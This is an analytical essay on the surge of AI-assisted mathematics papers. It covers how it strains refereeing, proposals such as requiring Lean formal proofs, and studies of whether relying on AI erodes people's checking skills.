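Abrishami's separate count for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, closely matches Jin and colleagues' total for August. But Abrishami found that only 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution, compared with Jin and colleagues' 14%. The two studies may use different thresholds for what counts as substantial. Jin and colleagues include any help, however small, with building a proof, formulating a problem or verifying a result.

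Both studies miss authors who used AI without saying so. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates from word choice that authors used a language model in about 54% of 2025 papers. Authors declared this in 0.81% of papers, mostly for polishing the English, so we can infer little from this gap about undisclosed help with proofs. Still, the mathematics figures are best read as minimums.

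There were 1,199 more mathematics papers in July than in March, and papers that disclosed AI use account for 711 (59%) of the increase. Some of these papers would have been written without AI, so the tools didn't necessarily cause that much of the growth. The number of papers that disclosed no AI use also grew, by about 10%.

The extra work falls unevenly on referees. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, almost 12% of papers disclosed substantive AI use, and Nee and colleagues found that submissions grew by 57%. In numerical analysis, fewer than 2% of papers disclosed such use. Many AI-assisted papers also make claims that someone will want to check. Jin and colleagues found 510 cases in which a paper with substantive AI use had, according to its authors, completely settled a named open problem.

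### Who will referee them?

Referees are mostly people who write papers, so the number of authors is a rough guide to the number of potential referees. Nee and colleagues found 17% more author names on mathematics papers in 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while the number of papers rose by 34%. If every author were equally able to referee, the refereeing work per person would have risen by 14%. But many of the new authors have little experience. The number of names with at least five papers, but none in the same months of the previous two years, rose from 90 to 267. If none of the additional authors could referee, the work per person would have risen by 34%.

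Craven expects the pool of referees to shrink. An editor usually asks somebody they know, or searches for people who have published on the subject. Craven thinks editors will avoid people known for producing papers with AI in bulk, because they won't trust those people to judge a proof. An editor who doesn't recognise such a person may send the paper to a non-expert. Either way, more requests go to the experts editors know, who then accept too many or refuse more often.

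Editors would directly lose few referees by avoiding heavy producers. Only 3.8% of author names appeared on five or more papers, and some of those people are established experts whom editors may keep asking. Editors would lose far more referees if they avoided everyone who had disclosed AI use.

Craven's other argument, about fairness, may matter more. Refereeing is generally thankless, and mathematicians do it partly because they want somebody to referee their own papers. Experienced people do slightly more than their share, since editors seldom ask beginners. A language model adds papers to this exchange but doesn't referee any in return. Craven says that in a day he could probably create two papers on minor but useful topics and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. If checking a paper takes eight to ten hours, as Greiffenhagen's editors estimated, other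 people would need 16 to 20 hours to check both.

The claim that expert checking is falling behind new papers is mostly a prediction, and the available data on delays can't test it because they predate the surge. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the American Mathematical Society's report for 2025, which gives a median time from submission to acceptance of 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17.0 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. Slow refereeing is not new. A mathematician writing for LSE (2015) described a year between submission and publication as quite common, and three or four years as nothing exceptional. Papers submitted in the summer of 2026 will mostly not receive a decision until the second half of 2027, so the surge's effect on delays won't be visible before then.

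Refusals to referee would give an earlier signal, but mathematics journals don't seem to publish how often referees decline. Michael Goldman, a research director at France's national research organisation CNRS, says he will "no longer spend hours tediously checking papers", especially for journals that forbid him to use a language model. He hasn't decided whether to give up refereeing altogether.

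Mathlib also depends on scarce expert time, since people review every addition. In the Lean forum thread *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers explained why this is hard to speed up. Contributors develop a shared understanding of why each definition takes the form it does. An AI could write and tidy a thousand proofs based on an awkward definition without pointing out that it made them all harder than necessary, so a reviewer has to notice the problem. Human review is probably a large part of why Mathlib grows more slowly than the AI-reviewed Tau Ceti, though Mathlib's reviewers are also choosier about what belongs in the library.

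### How much time would AI have to save?

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers and a referee spends 10 hours on each, or 1,000 hours in total. If submissions then grow by 56%, as in Craven's count, and the referees still have 1,000 hours, they can spend about 6.4 hours on each of the 156 papers. AI would have to save them the other 3.6 hours per paper, or 36%.

AI may not help with every part of the job, though. Suppose the referee spends 6 of the 10 hours checking correctness and the other 4 mainly deciding whether the result is new and important. If those 4 hours don't change, AI must cut the checking time by 60%, from 6 hours to 2.4.

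In general, let g be the number of papers divided by the earlier number, and let c be the share of a referee's time that goes into checking correctness. AI must then remove this share of the checking time:

(1 − 1/g) ÷ c

If the answer is more than 1, referees need extra time even when the check takes no time at all.

| Share of time spent on correctness | Papers grow by 33.5% | Papers grow by 56% | Papers double |
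|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | AI must remove 31% of it | 45% | 63% |
| 60% | 42% | 60% | 83% |
| 40% | 63% | 90% | Not enough: total time rises 20% |
| 20% | Not enough: total time rises 7% | Not enough: rises 25% | Not enough: rises 60% |

Nobody has measured which row is realistic. Checking correctness probably takes most of the time spent on a traditional report on a long paper. But if AI helps people write many correct but minor papers, prestigious journals will reject more of them after the first quick opinions, before anyone checks correctness. Judging importance would then take up a larger share of experts' time, and the realistic row would move down the table as submissions grow.

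The calculation assumes that submissions to journals grow as fast as papers on arXiv. Craven expects the extra papers to reach journals a few weeks after they appear on arXiv, but some authors may never submit theirs. The calculation also assumes that new papers are as long and difficult as old ones, and that the number of referees and their hours stay the same. Editors could reduce referees' work by rejecting more papers themselves, but authors often send a rejected paper to another journal, where somebody has to judge it again.

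The estimate also assumes that reading the AI's report takes no time, which is generous given the false alarms. A saving of 60% is possible but untested. Authors who check their drafts with AI may submit papers with fewer errors, but a referee can't tell which papers those are without reading them. A formal check could save much more time, since the referee would mainly have to read the statement and its definitions.

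Nee and colleagues point out that if the number of papers grows by a factor of g, AI saves referees no time, and referees work the same total hours as before, the time available per paper falls to 1/g of what it was. With 56% more papers, each would get 64% of the referee time it used to.

### Requiring formal proofs for AI-generated mathematics

In a 2025 talk, before the surge, the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed a stricter rule for AI. According to *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025), mathematicians would not accept an AI-generated text as a proof unless it came with formal definitions, theorems and proofs as well as an ordinary written explanation. Human referees would then vet all of it.

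Riehl told the Lean forum that she deliberately set a higher standard for proofs by language models than for human work. In her view, a human proof has more evidence behind it than what is written down. Its author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A language model can write a convincing proof without any such evidence behind it.

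Timothy Chow first worried about a double standard for human and AI proofs, since the origin of an argument shouldn't matter once somebody has properly vetted it. He later thought a double standard might be acceptable, but saw no clear line between the two kinds of proof. He had served on a prize committee that honoured a proof that relied on a computer algebra notebook. To run the notebook, he needed commercial software and a missing component that he had to email one of the authors for. He wasn't sure whether Riehl's rule would have disqualified the proof.

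Chow also pointed out that the rule rewards lying. If authors can avoid months of work in Lean by denying that they used AI, "we can predict what most people will do". Jason Rute had already met a mathematics PhD who took a key idea for his thesis problem from a language model and didn't want to admit it.

This objection is weaker now than it was in November 2025, because AI can do much of the formalization. When the work takes days instead of months, people have less reason to lie. For papers that are still hard to formalize, Terence Tao suggested formalizing only the most intricate part and justifying the rest in the usual way, and Riehl agreed that this made sense in many cases.

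Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. That would give editors a clear rule to apply, but enforcement would still depend on honest authors, because a referee usually can't tell whether an author followed it. Requiring a formal proof for every paper would remove the need to ask about AI use, but it would create extra work for people who never used AI.

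A different objection is that Riehl's rule deals with the easier part of refereeing. Kevin Carlson, who liked the proposal, expected correctness to become the "easy part" and thought importance would be much harder to verify. John Baez predicted that if universities and journals began to value formal proofs highly, people would produce many rigorous proofs of boring results. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new. In the workload model, Riehl's rule could solve the problem if checking correctness takes 60% of a referee's time, but not if it takes 20%.

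#### Axiom's papers

Some journal papers already come close to what Riehl proposed. About a week after OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May 2026, Axiom said that five leading journals had accepted papers built on proofs from its system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. The system translates a problem into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker verifies. Human mathematicians then write an article explaining the proof. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said that in some cases the system had solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours. The company had more papers under review.

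The acceptances show that journals will publish such work, but Axios does not name the journals or report what the referees did with the formal proofs. The referees may have read the Lean statement, run the code and spent the rest of their time judging the result's importance, or they may have ignored the code and checked the written article as usual. The first approach could save most of the time spent checking correctness, while the second would save none. Journals could find out which approach referees took by asking them how long they spent on such papers and whether they opened the Lean files.

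### Examining proofs in public

Marco Trombetti, a professor at the University of Naples, has built a website where anyone can post an AI-generated proof for others to examine. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) compares it to GitHub, where programmers share and correct code. Mathematicians can point out gaps, repair them, simplify an argument or note that the result is already known. The site could record who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable, so that each gets credit.

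Trombetti doesn't think Lean removes the need for this. He wants to know which assumption is key to a proof and which part might apply elsewhere. He also thinks that somebody who turns fifty pages of AI output into five clear ones has made an intellectual contribution. Public records could also prevent duplicated effort. When one journal rejects a paper, the next usually starts again without seeing the first referee's report. On ProofForum, everyone can see which proofs somebody has checked and which attempts have failed.

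However, ProofForum needs the same experts as the journals do. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory, and says he has not checked every detail himself. That is part of the experiment, but it leaves the checking to whoever reads them next. An editor asks a particular person to read a paper, while a proof on a public site might never be read. Few people hurried to read OpenAI's October papers, even though they had far more publicity. Credit might attract readers if the people who hire mathematicians take it seriously.

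### Doing without journals

Goldman would drop journals altogether. He considers five jobs they have traditionally done. arXiv already does two of them, making results available and recording who had them first. Journals are also supposed to guarantee correctness, but he says many reviewers skim the introduction and write a hasty report, and he now trusts a language model's audit more than a human one, including his own. The fourth job is helping people choose what to read, but he mostly hears about papers from arXiv, colleagues and seminars. The fifth is helping hiring and promotion committees judge whose work is good, which he thinks journals do badly.

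He is probably right that readers could manage without journals. But younger mathematicians, unlike a research director, need publications to get a job. Craven writes that funders and promotion committees treat a paper as worthless unless a journal has accepted it. Goldman agrees that evaluation has to change but admits he has "no clue" how. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks institutions to decide now which kinds of work will stay valuable as AI improves, and to say so in their job advertisements. But a committee that stops counting papers has to read some of them or ask an expert to, which takes time from the same people who check new papers.

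Closing journals would also remove the referee, who may be the only person outside the author's circle who ever works through a minor paper, even if only in part.

### Keeping company results out of journals

Craven also asks, more narrowly, why language models' output should go to journals at all, since AI companies don't need them. People need the credit from publications to get jobs and promotions. OpenAI needs funding, and raised $122 billion in March 2026, so a press release is more useful to it than a publication.

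This seems a fair way to share out referees' time, but it would save little of it. OpenAI's October release was enormous for a single author, but its 722 papers equal only about 11% of the mathematics papers posted on arXiv in August. Most of the growth in papers comes from individual mathematicians, who want publications as much as ever. The rule would also be awkward for papers like Axiom's, where a company's system finds the proof and people write the article. If a company's theorem matters, other mathematicians will want an expert to examine it wherever it appears.

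People could also get around the rule by putting their own names on an AI's work. Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns in *A new type of paper mill* that somebody could use AI to find good questions, answer a few of them correctly, filter the answers with formal proofs and sell the authorship. Existing paper mills sell fake research, which a careful referee can reject. These papers would be correct, and Dolores-Cuenca notes that journals have no step to confirm that authors know what is in their own papers. A referee who questioned the author in detail, as Nick Katz questioned Wiles, might find out, but that would take even more of the referee's time.

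## Do people who rely on these tools keep the skill of checking?

Freeing up referees' time only helps if referees are still good at finding mistakes. AI could leave mathematics with fewer such people in two ways. Experienced referees could lose the skill because a tool now does the work (deskilling), and learners could fail to acquire it because a tool did their practice for them. Experiments support the second worry better than the first, but nobody appears to have tested either on people who check mathematical proofs.

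### How people could lose the skill or never gain it

Experts who use AI reviews may get less practice at choosing which steps of a proof to check. Without one, a referee with an unfamiliar proof has to work out where a mistake is most likely to be, which was a large part of the job for the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed. An AI review gives the referee a list of suspicious steps, though judging them still takes skill.

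Experts may also stop paying close attention. Suppose an AI review misses a serious error in one paper out of 50. A referee who carefully rereads all 50 after the AI will find no serious missed error in 49 of them, and might reasonably decide to stop rereading. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, mentions similar behavior among recruiters who deferred to a high-quality AI tool and stopped improving, and physicians who thought less critically about a case when the system agreed with them. People might recover quickly once the tool is gone, since they have lost concentration more than ability.

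Students who rely on AI may never develop the skill of checking in the first place. A PhD student who spends a week on a small lemma learns which approaches fail and why, and may later recognise the same mistake in someone else's paper. If an AI proves the lemma in five minutes, the student misses that experience. An expert who notices their skill declining can referee without AI for a while, but a student may not realise they lack the skill.

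### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

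*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. If the patients were similar, about 60 more people in every thousand were left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. But the procedures weren't randomly assigned, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the results.

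*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
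| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns was small enough to be due to chance. The results for the less experienced doctors are rather uncertain, because three of those doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

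Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off, as you would expect if the cause was a lapse in attention. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, in which case they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. It didn't improve their results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

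A referee who uses AI on some papers and not on others is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. But the comparison is weaker in other ways. Finding a polyp mostly means seeing it, while finding a gap in a proof takes hours of reasoning. Mathematicians also practise checking when they do their own research, so they would still get some practice if they refereed with AI, unless AI took over the research too.

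Law may be a closer match for mathematics, since lawyers also have to read difficult text for flaws. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with AI. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. The senior lawyers seem to have learned from using the AI, while some junior ones may have relied on it instead of learning.

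### Students who let AI do the exercises

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have run randomized trials. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI help in mathematics for high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial gave nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a second used a version that included advice from teachers and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of answers. A third group worked without AI.

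The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the third group in an exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided this harm. Students who more than double their practice grades ought to do better in the exam too, but Bastani and colleagues report no such gain.

The students were learning to solve school problems, not to find faults in other people's proofs, so we can infer little about referees from the 17% figure. The gap between their practice and exam results is more relevant, because a thesis adviser who sees only a student's finished proofs could badly overestimate what the student can do alone.

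Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They asked adults to solve problems with fractions, gave some of them an AI assistant, and took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the others solved 74% and skipped fewer.

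But the first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weaker participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment screened participants with a test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The effect on correct answers is probably real, but the second experiment gives a safer estimate of its size.

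In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as participants without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may come from existing differences between the groups. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

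### Programmers learning to find bugs

Shen and Tamkin's experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is more relevant to refereeing because it tested whether people could find errors. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, by completing two coding tasks. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

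The programmers who used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports an average of 67% for those without AI, though the gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz implies about 65%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, which means recognising that code is wrong and explaining why. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

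They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
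| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the last row worked rather like a mathematician who keeps running a draft through an AI reviewer until the reviewer finds nothing wrong. They learned the least of any group, including those who had AI write everything. With only four people in the group, this could easily be chance, or the weakest programmers may have needed the most help. Authors who check their own papers with AI probably make them more accurate, but this result raises the possibility that the checks also stop them from learning to find the errors themselves.

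Programming students who use AI also remember less of the code they submit. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not. The AI group finished one task in about half the time. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line. The equivalent in mathematics would be an author who can't answer a referee's questions about their own proof.

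Reading someone else's code is closer to refereeing than writing code is. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people studied pieces of code with or without AI and then answered four questions about each. Both groups averaged about 3.2 out of 4, so AI neither improved nor harmed their understanding. They reacted 11.2% more slowly to a separate signal with AI, a sign that they were working harder mentally, though they did not report a heavier workload. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, and harder code might have given a different result.

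### What the reviews of this research add

For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, their March review at Stanford, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students did better while they had AI, but the effects were mixed when they worked without it. The November update (AI Hub for Education, 2026) covers 52 papers. The March review had found no studies of students in American schools, and the update adds five. AI Hub for Education still cautions against applying the findings to American schools in general.

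*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) draws on more than 75 studies, mostly randomized trials. After reading them, Deming was more optimistic than at the start of the year, when the few good studies clearly showed harm from unrestricted AI. Some of the more enthusiastic summaries deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of earlier studies of AI in education. All of them reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

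Nearly all this research concerns schools or undergraduate courses and lasts for minutes or months. Mathematicians take years to become good referees.

### Competitive programmers over several years

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so he looked for a pattern that AI use would tend to produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Careful programmers, or people who picked easier problems, could produce the same pattern.

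After the release of ChatGPT, users with more of this pattern improved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear effect among users who had qualified for two elite contests, which are held in person and ban AI. Among newer contestants in one of them, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI style tended to score higher, though the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

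Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to support their practice and others use it to avoid practising. The two groups have similar practice records but perform differently in a contest without AI. The contest results can't show that AI made the successful group better, because only the strongest people had qualified to compete.

Chess offers a more encouraging precedent. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But players training against a computer still have to find their own moves, whereas a student given an AI-written proof has no work to do unless they look for some.

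### People who formalized proofs with AI

Only one of these studies, a very small one, involves mathematical proofs. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people, mostly postgraduate or postdoctoral researchers, to translate six written proofs into Lean, three without AI tools and three with any tools they liked.

The tools raised the chance of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50, and had no clear effect on the time taken. Five of the seven people still did most of the work themselves and used AI to complete lines or search for lemmas. One person with little experience of Lean or mathematics let AI do nearly everything and got only one problem right.

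That person might have done badly without AI too. Collins and colleagues ran the study before AI agents that can formalize whole papers became popular. Today the same person would probably get more of the problems right, so their score would no longer reveal the lack of skill. The study also didn't test whether anyone became better or worse at formalizing proofs alone afterwards.

The accompanying survey suggests that many people don't want to hand everything over to AI. Of the 27 who described how they would like to work, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, and two-thirds wanted to use AI but keep control of the creative or strategic decisions. The survey dates from late 2025 and recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so it is weak evidence of how most mathematicians feel now.

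### Training young mathematicians

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, make the argument about training in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, published by Amazon Science. In the summer of 2025 they used AI to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, when it would normally have taken months. They already knew roughly how the proofs should go, and the AI filled in the details. About a quarter of the AI's proofs were wrong, but Kearns and Roth could deal with the errors because they knew how to recognise a bad proof.

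They had learned that as junior researchers, by working through technical arguments for years. PhD students develop a sense of which approaches are promising and which problems are leading them astray by doing work that AI now does for them. Kearns and Roth ask how students will gain the experience they need to use AI well. They recommend that junior researchers write papers the old-fashioned way even when AI would be faster, perhaps with separate training in AI tools.

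The 25% error rate is out of date, and it is unclear whether better models strengthen or weaken the argument. If AI makes fewer errors, people need to catch fewer of them. But the remaining errors are likely to be subtler, and students will see fewer obvious mistakes to learn from.

One reply is that proof assistants are unusually good teaching tools. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, told the Simons Foundation that students normally hand in exercises weekly and wait perhaps a week for feedback, while Lean gives it immediately. He called this "a complete game changer". Writing formal proofs also forces students to be precise, since they can't justify a step in Lean by writing "clearly". In June 2025 the foundation brought together 57 early-career researchers, who started with undergraduate exercises and later helped finish formalizing the prime number theorem, which describes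 how primes thin out among larger numbers.

Shen and Tamkin's results support this reply as long as students write the proofs themselves. A student working in Lean gets frequent errors and has to understand each one, as the programmers without AI did. If an AI agent repairs the code until Lean accepts it, the student gets a correct proof but doesn't learn from fixing the errors.

AI reviews could teach in a similar way. In Google's survey of STOC authors about its Paper Assistant Tool, 75% of respondents saw educational value in it. But they were mostly judging a tool that had just helped them, and nobody tested whether students learned anything. Students would probably learn more by looking for errors themselves before reading the AI's report.

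Another reply is that earlier tools took over routine work without ending expertise. Kearns and Roth themselves mention compilers, which turn ordinary code into instructions for a computer's hardware. Most programmers stopped writing those instructions by hand in the 1960s, though the best still understood enough about compilers to reason about what their programs would do. The comparison fits a proof-checking kernel, which follows fixed rules and rarely fails, but it fits an AI review poorly, because only someone who can check the proof themselves can tell whether the review is right.

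The replies leave open whether students should practise without AI or only take tests without it. Yao cites a 2026 MIT committee that suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments when the main assessment bans it. Kearns and Roth's rule protects practice but is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. The committee's approach is easier to enforce because exams can be held in person, but students may learn that they relied too heavily on AI only after they fail.

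### New jobs for experts

If machines do more of the routine checking, experts could spend their time on other parts of oversight, such as leading formalization projects. De Moura compares the mathematician to a programme manager who designs the project while people around the world fill in the holes. Johan Commelin did this for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and had to understand the proof well enough to divide it into pieces. AI agents may now fill in many of the holes, which would remove the small tasks that taught newcomers like Bhavik Mehta how such a proof works.

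Vetting definitions is another, and probably the one that most needs human experts at present. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a Lean library for economics and computation, which its developers built with AI agents between April and June. They sent the agents more than 2,000 prompts in about six weeks. One of their lessons is that people matter most when turning informal mathematics into formal statements. OpenAI's programming agent Codex wrote the first draft of that lesson from its own records.

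Experts could also audit the AI reviewers. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reading the argument critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement between the models as confirmation, because they can make the same errors. He worries most about an extra assumption slipping into an otherwise sensible argument, which takes real expertise to notice.

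Idrissi would accept evidence that an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. But he asks how anyone would know it stays reliable if people stopped checking, since it might perform differently after an update or on a new subject. Regular audits would show whether it was still reliable, and they would also give referees a reason to keep practising without AI. A journal could ask for a fully human report on one paper in twenty. This would use up some of the time AI had saved, and referees are already short of time.

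In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu thinks writing up proofs is becoming the new bottleneck, because AI has made finding them much faster but still needs a lot of human help to make them understandable. Idrissi finds that models bury the key point in a turn of phrase and write several paragraphs on elementary details. Anyone who rewrites such a proof has to follow every step, so digesting AI proofs keeps the skill of checking in use in a way that managing a project may not.

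All four jobs suit people who can already judge a proof, but it is much less clear how a beginner would learn to judge one. A supervised student could start by digesting short AI proofs, since working out the purpose of each step is close to the old training. The student would still miss the experience of trying an approach that fails.

### Hiring and credit

Mathematicians will do these jobs only if doing so helps them get hired. Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. After verifying the proof, he and his adviser spent three weeks rewriting it until the main idea was clear. Partway through, he began to worry that somebody else would publish first.

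Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does what is best individually and everybody ends up worse off. You can beat people who take three weeks to explain their proofs by publishing at once, and if they publish at once, you have to do the same or lose the credit. So everyone publishes unexplained proofs, though most might prefer that everyone take the three weeks.

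This is why Harlev wants job advertisements to name the work that committees value. Committees would then have to give that work real weight, and journals would change their instructions to reviewers in the same way. He has strong opinions about which activities should count but wants each institution to choose for itself, because agreeing on a list would take too long. He suggests that small journals go first, since they can change quickly.

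Letting each department choose which skills to reward is risky for students, who train for years before they apply for jobs. A student who spends a year checking definitions because one university values it may find that other universities do not. But waiting for general agreement seems worse, because departments would keep rewarding speed in the meantime.

So far there is little sign that committees have changed. The changes Harlev mentions are mostly at journals and conferences, such as limits on submissions and restrictions on AI writing. TMLR, a machine learning journal, now gives clear writing more weight in acceptance decisions, which at least rewards part of digestion.

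Journals may soon make it harder for committees to assess candidates. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI did. Baker agrees, but asks who will then judge the person's contribution when someone applies for a job, tenure or a prize. A strong publication list used to be decent evidence that its author could check a difficult proof, because writing the papers required it. Now a committee that wants to know whether a candidate has this skill may have to ask them to explain a proof at a blackboard and answer questions.

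### Testing referees directly

Researchers could test whether AI reviews weaken refereeing skill in much the same way as Bastani and colleagues tested school students. They would recruit both established referees and PhD students, to separate deskilling from failure to acquire skill, and start by measuring how well each person finds errors without AI. They would then assign people at random to one of three ways of refereeing for six months:

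- without AI
- with an AI review from the start
- with an AI review only after writing their own report

At the end, everyone would read a new set of proofs without AI. Some would contain a planted error, such as a false or missing step. Others would be correct, so that the test also measures false objections. Participants would have to explain each error and say whether the proof could be repaired. A second test a month later, with no AI use in between, would show whether any loss of skill is temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect it is for doctors.

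To find out whether relying on AI weakens people's checking skills, researchers need to compare people who have used it with people who haven't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show that AI had harmed anyone's skill. The experiment NeurIPS has planned couldn't settle the question either, even if it added an unaided test at the end, because it assigns AI paper by paper and the same reviewer may work both with and without it.

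Testing referees on whole papers would take too long. Suppose referees normally find half of the planted errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. By the standard formula, they need about 385 readings of faulty proofs in each group. At eight hours per paper, two groups would take more than 6,000 hours. With short proofs that take half an hour each, the same number of readings would take about 385 hours, plus time for the correct proofs and for some extra readings, which are needed because results from the same person tend to be similar. But short proofs don't test whether a referee can find the one doubtful page in a long paper, so a smaller group should also read a few full papers.

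The hardest part would be keeping the control group from using AI. The final test could take place in person, but nobody can supervise six months of refereeing. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem in their short experiment by recording participants' screens. Referees might accept that for an afternoon but probably not for six months, so the researchers would have to ask them about their AI use and expect some untrue answers.

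## What do mathematicians and forecasters expect?

An experiment on referees would take most of a year, but journals and departments are making decisions now, so they have to rely on forecasts. The forecasts differ mainly on what will happen once nobody can read all the proofs. Some mathematicians expect people to trust results more widely because a kernel has checked them. Others expect experts to spend their time on what results mean, and still others fear that unread proofs will use up the attention experts have left. All three could happen at once in different fields.

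### Trusting results without reading the proofs

Kevin Buzzard has argued for years that proof assistants should play a large part in mathematics. In a post quoted by skybrian in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he traces this view to nine years earlier, when he realised he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details. Language models gave him another reason. In a 2025 message quoted in *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025), he said he felt much less motivated to read a model's paper because it did not come from "someone who believed that what they are writing is true".

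Kontorovich asks readers to imagine an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the faulty one and might still miss the error. He thinks even 99.999% accuracy would not be enough, since he still couldn't tell which papers to build on. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements.

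This standard seems too strict, because mathematicians already build on results from journals where far more than one paper in 100,000 is faulty. Kontorovich answers that readers learn to judge human papers by their style and their treatment of awkward cases, while an AI's papers all look equally good.

OpenAI's October release was quite close to the system Kontorovich imagined. The company withdrew three of 722 papers, or 0.4%, and Xena reports that none of the three had Lean code. That fits his view, but it is weak evidence because only about 45% of the papers had any Lean code. If the three errors were distributed at random, there would be about a one in six chance that none was in a paper with Lean code.

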